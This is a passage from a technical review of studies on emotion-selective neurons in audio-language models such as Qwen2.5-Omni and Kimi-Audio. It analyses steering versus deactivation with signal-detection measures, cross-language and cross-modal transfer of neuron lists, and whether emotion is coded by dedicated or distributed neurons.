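| Phi-4-multimodal, angry clips, VESUS | 11.8 | 13.4 | 15.5 | 27.2 | 64.7 |
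| DeSTA2.5-Audio, questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recall reached 100% in 15 of the 18 combinations. At the strengths needed for full recall, the intervention also switched the model's answer on some clips of the opposite category, and Peng and Nuchged describe the effect as a bias toward one answer rather than a selective recovery of the right one.

Adding the same vector to every clip can hardly do more than change how readily the model answers "angry". If it raises the log-odds of "angry" by the same amount on each clip, the clips stay in the same order and AUC doesn't change. If the model separates angry from neutral speech with a d′ of 3, pushing the hit rate to 99.5% raises the false-alarm rate to 34%. With a d′ of 1.5, the false-alarm rate reaches 86%.

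The researchers found the same pattern with far smaller edits. They trained sparse autoencoders on the late layers, and between 33 and 102 features accounted for 95% of the estimated influence on the answer. Editing only those features brought recall to 99% or more in 17 of the 18 combinations. Some of these features track the sound itself. On the angry and neutral clips of CREMA-D, the activity of one influential feature in Qwen2.5-Omni had a correlation of −0.73 with variation in loudness. But two of the three most influential features for choosing between "angry" and "neutral" were also among the top three for choosing between "question" and "statement". These two shared features may respond to expressive speech in general, or help the model choose between answers of any kind.

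### What a gain could do for sensitivity

Zhao and colleagues multiply the activity of chosen neurons, and unlike adding a fixed direction, this can change sensitivity. Suppose the model adds evidence from its anger neurons to independent evidence from everything else. Each source alone would give a d′ of 1, and the model gives the anger neurons a weight w relative to the rest. Then

d′ = (w + 1) / √(w² + 1)

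With equal weights (w = 1), d′ is 1.41. Silencing the anger neurons sets w to 0 and lowers d′ to 1, a real loss of recognition. Amplifying them by half sets w to 1.5 and lowers d′ slightly, to 1.39, because the model now gives them too much weight. Amplification raises d′ only if they had too little weight to begin with. For example, increasing w from 0.5 to 0.75 raises d′ from 1.34 to 1.40.

Steering would raise recall for anger but might not improve sensitivity, even when the neurons do supply evidence of anger. Deactivation is the more informative test. Steering becomes interesting if the model underuses the voice, as Peng and Nuchged found in several cases, because amplifying neurons that carry information from the voice could then improve recognition as well as shift the answers.

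### Why a push still counts as a cause

A defender of the emotion-neuron studies can reply that neurons which push the model toward "anger" still have a causal role, because changing them changes the answer and changing random neurons doesn't. Zhao and colleagues describe their subject as emotion decisions, which fits this reading.

A push toward answering "angry" might be a sensible part of recognition. A listener who knows that a caller has just lost their savings needs less evidence from the voice to conclude that the caller is angry. Neurons that adjusted how much evidence is needed to fit the circumstances would be useful, though they would not be detecting anger in the voice.

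I think the reply shows that the neurons have some effect, but it requires dropping the stronger conclusion that the model uses them to recognize anger.

If amplifying anger neurons only lowered a model's cutoff for answering "anger", a company that did this to catch more angry callers would also flag more calm ones. It could get the same result more simply by lowering the probability required to accept that answer.

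### Measurements that would decide

Most of the missing measurements require no new interventions. A full confusion table, which counts how often the model gives each label to clips of each emotion, would supply the hits, false alarms and d′ for each set of silenced neurons. Storing the probability of every option would supply AUC as well. Asking about the same clips in other ways would help separate a preference for a word from a change in what the model detects. If silencing the anger neurons makes the model less likely to answer "anger" because it detects less anger, it should also make the model more likely to say that an angry speaker sounds calm.

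Neuroscientists can ask similarly open questions when they stimulate the brains of patients, who can describe what they see. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) describes a patient with epilepsy who, without being given a list of colors to choose from, reported a "blue, purple colour" when researchers stimulated one site in the visual cortex. Recordings from the same electrode then showed that the site responded most to blue-purple.

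Clips graded by the strength of the emotion would give a finer test. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) summarizes the experiments on monkeys that serve as the model for this test. A monkey watched a cloud of moving dots and reported its direction by looking at one of two lights. The researchers varied the share of dots that moved together from 0% (pure noise) to 100%. On half the trials they electrically stimulated a cluster of neurons in visual area MT that respond most strongly to one direction, and they compared the monkey's choices with and without stimulation.

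For speech, researchers could blend a neutral and an angry recording of the same sentence by the same speaker in several steps, and have human listeners check each one. The invented figures below are for the earlier masks applied to clips at four strengths of anger. Each step gives the unaltered model one more standard deviation of evidence.

| "Anger" answers (%) | Strength 0 (neutral) | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
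|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 15 | 49 | 83 | 98 |
| Mask A, which changes only bias | 7.5 | 33 | 71 | 94 |
| Mask B, which lowers sensitivity | 15 | 37 | 65 | 86 |

At strength 1 the masks are hard to tell apart. Over the whole range, mask A shifts the curve sideways by a constant 0.4 steps, while mask B flattens it, so each extra step of anger changes the answers less. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* describes this kind of analysis for monkeys that judged an ambiguous cylinder. The researchers fitted one pair of curves that could differ only by a sideways shift and another pair that could also differ in slope. In one monkey, at the sites with a significant effect, stimulation shifted the curve by 0.66 of its standard deviation.

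A sideways shift could still mean either that stimulation added evidence for one direction or that it made the monkey prefer that answer. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys respond whenever they were ready. Stimulation sped up decisions for the neurons' preferred direction and slowed decisions for the opposite one, and it affected response times even when it didn't change the choice. These results fit the idea that stimulation adds to the evidence a monkey accumulates, but a monkey that leaned toward one answer from the start might respond similarly.

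The damage experiments are less ambiguous. Newsome and colleagues report that after a small chemical lesion in MT, the share of dots that had to move together for the monkey to be right 82% of the time rose three- to eightfold. The monkey's threshold for detecting the orientation of a faint pattern did not change. A higher threshold for both directions of motion is a loss of sensitivity, which a preference for one answer would not produce. The equivalent test in a speech model would be to silence the anger neurons and measure how much stronger the anger in a clip must be for the model to tell it from neutral speech as reliably as before.

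Newsome and colleagues also tested whether the neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkey's performance. They calculated how accurately an observer could judge the direction by comparing one neuron's activity with that of an imagined neuron preferring the opposite direction. To reach the same accuracy in one experiment, this observer needed 4.4% of the dots to move together and the monkey needed 6.1%. Researchers could do the same for speech by computing d′ from the activity of the anger neurons alone, on all clips, including those the model gets wrong, and comparing it with the d′ of the model's answers.

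## Whether the same neurons matter across recordings, languages and tasks

If certain neurons help a model recognize anger, silencing them should also impair anger recognition on recordings unlike those used to select them. Most experiments so far have tested neurons on new clips from the same corpus, so neurons that respond to one speaker or microphone could still pass these tests.

On new data, researchers can silence the neurons they already chose and see whether recall falls for the same emotion, or they can run the selector again and see whether it picks the same neurons. These tests can disagree. If thousands of neurons each carry a little information about anger, selections from two datasets could share few neurons, yet silencing either set could still lower recall for anger on the other dataset. Two selections could also agree on neurons that are active during angry speech in every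 corpus but that the model uses to recognize anger in only one.

### From one English corpus to another

In the January study, Zhao and colleagues chose neurons for each emotion using one of their three English corpora, then silenced them while Qwen2.5-Omni classified clips from another. In all six such transfers, silencing the neurons chosen for an emotion tended to lower recall most for that emotion, at least among the emotions that both corpora contain.

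However, the effects stayed strong between some pairs of corpora and weakened a lot between others, and a list of neurons could transfer better in one direction than in the other. This could happen if speakers in the two corpora express emotion through different cues. Suppose actors in one corpus always shout when angry, while podcast speakers sometimes shout and sometimes go quiet. Neurons chosen on the acted corpus would mostly respond to loudness and miss the quiet anger in the podcasts. Neurons chosen on the podcasts would still matter for the acted corpus, because some of them would respond to loudness.

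The neutral neurons transferred least reliably. Silencing them often had a small effect on neutral clips in the new corpus, or affected other emotions instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the point at which the model defaults to "neutral" may depend on the corpus.

### Twelve languages, one corpus each

The August study by Zhao and colleagues is a much larger test, with four models: Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni. They chose neurons using corpora in eight languages (Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu) and kept French, German, Persian and Russian for testing only. Each language had one corpus and up to 150 test clips for each of five emotions.

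They first selected neurons separately for each of the eight languages and compared the lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was below 0.10 for most pairs of languages and reached 0.15 or 0.16 for a few. An index of 0.10 means that two lists of equal length share 18% of their neurons. Random lists at the usual selection rate would have an index of about 0.0025.

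The rankings behind the lists agreed somewhat more. Across all neurons, the correlation between two languages' rankings was mostly 0.10 to 0.25 in Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, and as high as about 0.6 in MiniCPM-o-4.5. Low overlap is expected with a cutoff this strict. If two languages' scores followed a normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.6, their top 0.5% would share only about 16% of neurons, a Jaccard index of 0.09. This is only a rough guide because real selector scores are not normally distributed.

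Although the lists shared few neurons, many of them worked in other languages. On the four held-out languages, deactivating the English lists' neurons gave average self–cross gaps of −5.6 points in Audio Flamingo 3, −12.8 in Kimi-Audio, −7.9 in MiniCPM-o-4.5 and −6.8 in Qwen2.5-Omni. On the eight selection languages, the gaps were −5.9, −13.0, −6.0 and −7.1, respectively.

Lists chosen in the test language were not always better. Silencing Qwen2.5-Omni's Polish lists gave a gap of only −0.3 on Polish clips, while silencing its Amharic lists gave −8.0 on the same clips. This is probably because the model barely recognizes emotion in the Polish corpus. Its average recall there is 22.4%, just above chance, so almost nine in ten of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and the selector had few clips on which the model had really recognized the emotion. Even a model with a good set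 of emotion neurons could yield a poor list from such clips.

### Combining evidence across languages

Zhao and colleagues therefore tried to find neurons that are selective for an emotion in several languages at once. Their method, Consistency-Regularized Fusion (CR-Fusion), starts with each neuron's ConAct score s for an emotion in each of the eight languages. Scores from different languages may have different ranges, so the method first puts them on a common scale:

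z = (s − mean of s in that language) / (standard deviation of s in that language)

The mean and standard deviation cover every combination of neuron and emotion. Each neuron then has eight values of z for each emotion, one per language. The method computes their average μ and their standard deviation σ, and scores the neuron by

score = μ − λ × σ

λ sets how heavily a neuron is penalized for being selective in some languages but not others. The method then selects the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion, as usual.

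They compared this with two simpler methods. Joint Fusion adds up the raw activity counts from all eight languages and applies ConAct to the total. Overlap Fusion scores each neuron by its lowest z across the languages and requires the neuron to prefer the same emotion in all of them.

In the invented example below, neuron D is strongly selective in two of four languages and hardly selective in the other two, while neuron E is moderately selective in all four.

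| Neuron | z in each language | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.3 | Score, λ = 1 | Lowest z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8, 7, 1, 0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2 |

With a small penalty, D ranks slightly above E because D's average is higher. E ranks well above D with a penalty of 1 or under Overlap Fusion.

The next table gives the self–cross gaps on the four held-out languages, with deactivation before the slash and steering at α = 0.5 after it. The first column uses whichever of the eight single-language lists did best.

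| Gap (points) | Best single language | Overlap Fusion | Joint Fusion | CR-Fusion, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −5.6 / +2.7 | −8.9 / +1.5 | −9.6 / +3.8 | −9.9 / +4.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | −15.0 / +5.1 | −7.7 / +3.4 | −17.6 / +6.3 | −19.3 / +6.3 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −9.5 / +5.5 | −5.4 / +2.7 | −7.6 / +3.9 | −9.5 / +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −6.8 / +4.0 | +0.4 / +0.3 | −6.3 / +3.6 | −7.9 / +3.6 |

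CR-Fusion gave the largest gap under deactivation in three models and tied with the Mandarin lists in MiniCPM-o-4.5. Under steering it did best or tied for best in three models and did slightly worse than the Mandarin lists in Qwen2.5-Omni. The comparison is demanding because nobody would know in advance which of the eight languages would give the best list. However, Zhao and colleagues chose λ = 0.3 from a sweep averaged over all twelve languages, so the held-out languages had some influence on the method. Joint Fusion has no such setting, and it nearly matched CR-Fusion in Audio Flamingo 3.

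They also removed each of the eight languages in turn and chose the neurons again each time. No single language accounted for CR-Fusion's advantage. Most removals weakened it, including the removal of languages with few emotional recordings, such as Amharic and Urdu.

### Why strict agreement selects worse neurons

Overlap Fusion was the weakest of the three fusion methods under steering in all four models, and under deactivation in all but Audio Flamingo 3, although it seems the most careful because it accepts only neurons selected in every language.

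This is partly because one bad measurement can exclude a useful neuron. If a useful neuron has a 70% chance of passing the cutoff in each language, and the chances are independent, it passes in all eight only about 6% of the time. Some of the eight measurements are very noisy because the model recognized few clips in those languages.

Zhao and colleagues give a more general argument. They write a neuron's score in one language as

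s = θ + δ + ξ

where θ is the neuron's selectivity for the emotion in languages generally, δ is a real departure from it in this language, and ξ is sampling noise. The researchers judge a list by its average effect over new languages. If those languages resemble the eight, the neurons with the highest θ are the best choice, and the plain average of the scores is a good estimate of θ. A penalty for disagreement should therefore help very little, and the best λ should be close to zero.

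A large penalty can also do harm. Disagreement between languages includes the noise ξ, so the penalty removes neurons measured on few clips along with those truly specific to one language. Among top-scoring neurons, those with higher scores also tend to vary more, so a large penalty leaves neurons that are equally weak in every language.

The results matched these predictions. Effects were strongest at small values of λ and fell sharply beyond about 1. By λ = 3, the lists had little more effect than random ones in all four models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the gap between them under deactivation changed sign.

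### How much the languages share

Transfer shows that the lists have something in common without showing how much. To estimate it, Zhao and colleagues split each neuron's firing probability into parts:

P = m + u + b + γ + noise

Here m is the neuron's usual activity, u is how much more or less it fires in a given language, and b is how much more or less it fires for a given emotion across all languages. The term γ is the part of its response to an emotion that is specific to one language. The language-invariant share is the variance of b divided by the combined variance of b and γ.

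Suppose a neuron fires at 40% of positions for anger and 20% for neutral speech in English, and at 30% and 10% in Polish. It fires less in Polish overall, but anger adds 20 percentage points in both languages, so its share is 1. If the Polish figures were 10% for anger and 30% for neutral speech, the neuron would fire more for anger in English but more for neutral speech in Polish, and its share would be 0.

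Among the top-ranked neurons, the share was 0.30 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.43 in Audio Flamingo 3, 0.52 in Kimi-Audio and 0.59 in MiniCPM-o-4.5. Zhao and colleagues corrected for sampling noise with the binomial estimate, which is too low, so some of what they counted as γ is probably noise and the true share may be higher. They also computed the share only for neurons with a strong preference in the pooled data, which favors neurons that behave alike across languages and could make the share too high.

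The share was highest for neutral (0.52 on average) and fear (0.50), and lower for anger and sadness (0.43 each) and happiness (0.41). Yet interventions on neutral and fear had the weakest and least stable effects. These results are compatible because the share measures activity, while the gap depends on answers, which are limited by low recall for fear and a tendency to answer "neutral".

With one corpus per language, γ also includes differences between recordings, such as natural podcast speech in English and simulated emotion in Italian. In a later analysis, Zhao and colleagues found that similarity between corpora was linked at least as closely to whether the speech was acted or natural as to how related the languages were. They propose separating the two effects by using both acted and natural corpora in at least one language. The January transfers come close to this for English, with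 acted conversations, a television series and podcasts. Transfer was already partial among these, so some of the loss between corpora occurs without a change of language.

### New speakers and faces

In their March study on emotional voice conversion, Zhao and colleagues tested transfer to new speakers by choosing neurons from conversions of six English speakers' recordings and holding out two others. Steering at α = 1 in Qwen2.5-Omni still made the two held-out speakers' sentences sound angry about as well as before. The gain was smaller but positive for surprise, noticeably lower for sadness, and close to zero or slightly negative for happiness.

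There were only two new speakers, so one unusual voice could account for much of the difference between emotions. The new speakers also read all 350 sentences in the database, including the 200 the researchers had used to choose neurons, so the experiment tests new voices more than new words.

In the companion study on speech and faces, Zhao and colleagues used three models that accept both sound and images. They chose one set of neuron lists using MSP-Podcast clips and another using AffectNet, a collection of facial photographs. Lists for the same emotion overlapped more than lists for different emotions, though the overlap was small. They then silenced the neurons chosen from faces while the models classified speech, and the neurons chosen from speech while the models classified faces.

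| Self–cross gap under deactivation (points) | Gemma-4-12B-it | MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, neurons chosen from speech | −16.3 | −7.0 | −13.5 |
| Speech, neurons chosen from faces | −9.4 | −4.9 | −8.4 |
| Faces, neurons chosen from faces | −28.3 | −11.2 | −10.7 |
| Faces, neurons chosen from speech | −18.9 | −5.1 | −6.5 |

The transferred lists had 45% to 70% of the effect of the lists chosen for the task itself. This is strong evidence against the explanation that the speech results come from neurons that respond only to loudness, pitch or spoken words. A photograph has none of these, so such neurons could not affect the recognition of faces.

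A bias toward certain answers could still transfer between the tasks, because both ask the model to choose from the same five emotion names. Ablating neurons that make the model more likely to pick "anger" would lower recall for both angry faces and angry voices. Zhao and colleagues argue, partly because the answer options were shuffled, that the neurons are not purely lexical, but they accept that neurons in late layers may partly represent the choice between emotion categories.

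### Where the neurons are

Researchers can also compare the layers that the chosen neurons come from. This is a looser comparison than checking whether the neurons are the same, since two lists could come from the same layers but share no neurons.

| Study and task | Model | Layers with the most chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|
| January, recognition | Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 | 0, 6–8 and 19–22 |
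| March, voice conversion | Qwen2.5-Omni | about 11–15 |
| March, voice conversion | Kimi-Audio | 19–22, with peaks at 26 |
| August, speech and faces | Qwen2.5-Omni | a band in the middle |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the neurons for recognizing emotion and those for expressing it seem to lie in different layers, which would suggest that the model uses different neurons for the two tasks. In Kimi-Audio, layers 19 to 22 are prominent for both tasks, so layer location doesn't suggest separate neurons there.

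However, the two recognition studies found different layer patterns in Qwen2.5-Omni. Both used ConAct on MSP-Podcast at the same selection rate, but the January study found a cluster of neurons in the first layer, while the companion study found few in early layers. This may be because the companion study had fear in place of surprise and used fewer clips. It may also be because Zhao and colleagues excluded only padding and special markers from the January counts, while the companion study also excluded the words of the instruction.

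Including the instruction's positions when calculating firing probability could make differences in clip length look like differences in emotion. Suppose a neuron is active at 80% of sound positions and never on the 60 positions of the instruction. Its firing probability is 0.50 for clips with 100 sound positions and 0.57 for clips with 150. If sad clips were longer on average, a neuron that only distinguishes sound from text would look selective for sadness. Such neurons may be common in the first layer, where sound and text have just entered the decoder. Recomputing the January lists without the instruction's positions would test whether clip length affected them.

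The layer counts also show only where the chosen neurons are concentrated, not how much each layer contributes to the effect. Zhao and colleagues repeated the March experiment on Qwen2.5-Omni's speech-synthesis component and could still select neurons there, but steering them had almost no selective effect on emotion.

### Dedicated neurons or a distributed code

These results could mean that a model has a compact set of neurons dedicated to each emotion, which each selection finds imperfectly. They could also mean that the model spreads information about each emotion over many neurons, so that each selection takes a different sample of them. The group's January study concludes that compact emotion-sensitive units exist, but its March study describes the neurons as "distributed rather than ultra-sparse".

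The readings predict different results for experiments that researchers could run on the existing models.

| Experiment | Dedicated neurons | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Choose neurons again on other clips from the same corpus | Mostly the same neurons | Many different neurons |
| Silence only the neurons that two lists share | Most of the loss remains | The loss shrinks with the number silenced |
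| Silence more and more neurons from the ranking | The loss levels off early | The loss keeps growing |
| Exclude the first list and choose a second from the rest | The second list does little | The second list still works |

In the March study, Zhao and colleagues chose one list of neurons with an automatic judge and another with human judges. The lists had an average Jaccard index of only 0.118, although they came from the same model, task and database. Both lists worked, and their neurons were spread over the layers in nearly the same way. Changing the judge reduced overlap almost as much as changing the language, so the low overlap between languages is weak evidence of a difference between languages.

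The tests of different selection rates also suggest that each emotion is encoded across many neurons. In both the January and March studies, the effect on the target emotion kept growing as the sets of selected neurons got larger. If only a few dozen neurons encoded the emotion, most of the effect would have appeared at the smallest rates.

Overlap Fusion should do well if the same small set of neurons matters for every language, because those neurons would score highly in all of them. It did poorly in three models, but in Audio Flamingo 3 it gave an average gap of −9.7 points across all twelve languages, close to CR-Fusion's −9.9 and much larger than the −5.8 of the best single language. That model may have a more clearly shared core of emotion neurons than the others.

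In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits in text models can share a core even when they overlap little. A circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that reproduces most of its performance on a task. They had five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and searched for circuits separately with rare words and common words. The circuits differed, but each worked about as well on words of other frequencies. In the four larger models, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on new words of the same frequency also gave different circuits.

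Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search finds one of many interchangeable circuits. When they trained small models to use two different rules, their tests detected the difference. Their method could be applied to emotion neurons by silencing only those that two languages share. If that caused most of the loss from silencing the full list, the low overlap would come from neurons near the list's cutoff that hardly matter.

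Noise in the scores also lowers overlap. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the data for three text tasks 100 times and searched for circuits each time. The circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They distinguish instability, which more data or better methods might reduce, from cases where several answers would fit equally well even with unlimited data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that found more similar circuits across four samples of 1,000 examples than an established method did, while reproducing the model's behavior about as well.

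Emotion researchers could estimate this noise without new interventions by drawing many random subsets of the selection clips from one corpus, choosing neurons on each, and counting how often each neuron is chosen. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses a similar rule for image networks, keeping a component only if it is selected often enough and leaving out borderline cases. The resulting sets were almost identical across 40 random seeds, with an average overlap of 0.973 over 100 image classes. If a few hundred neurons were chosen for anger in nearly every subset, they would be good candidates for a dedicated set. If thousands of neurons were each chosen only occasionally, and silencing any large group of them lowered recall for anger, the model would be using a distributed code.
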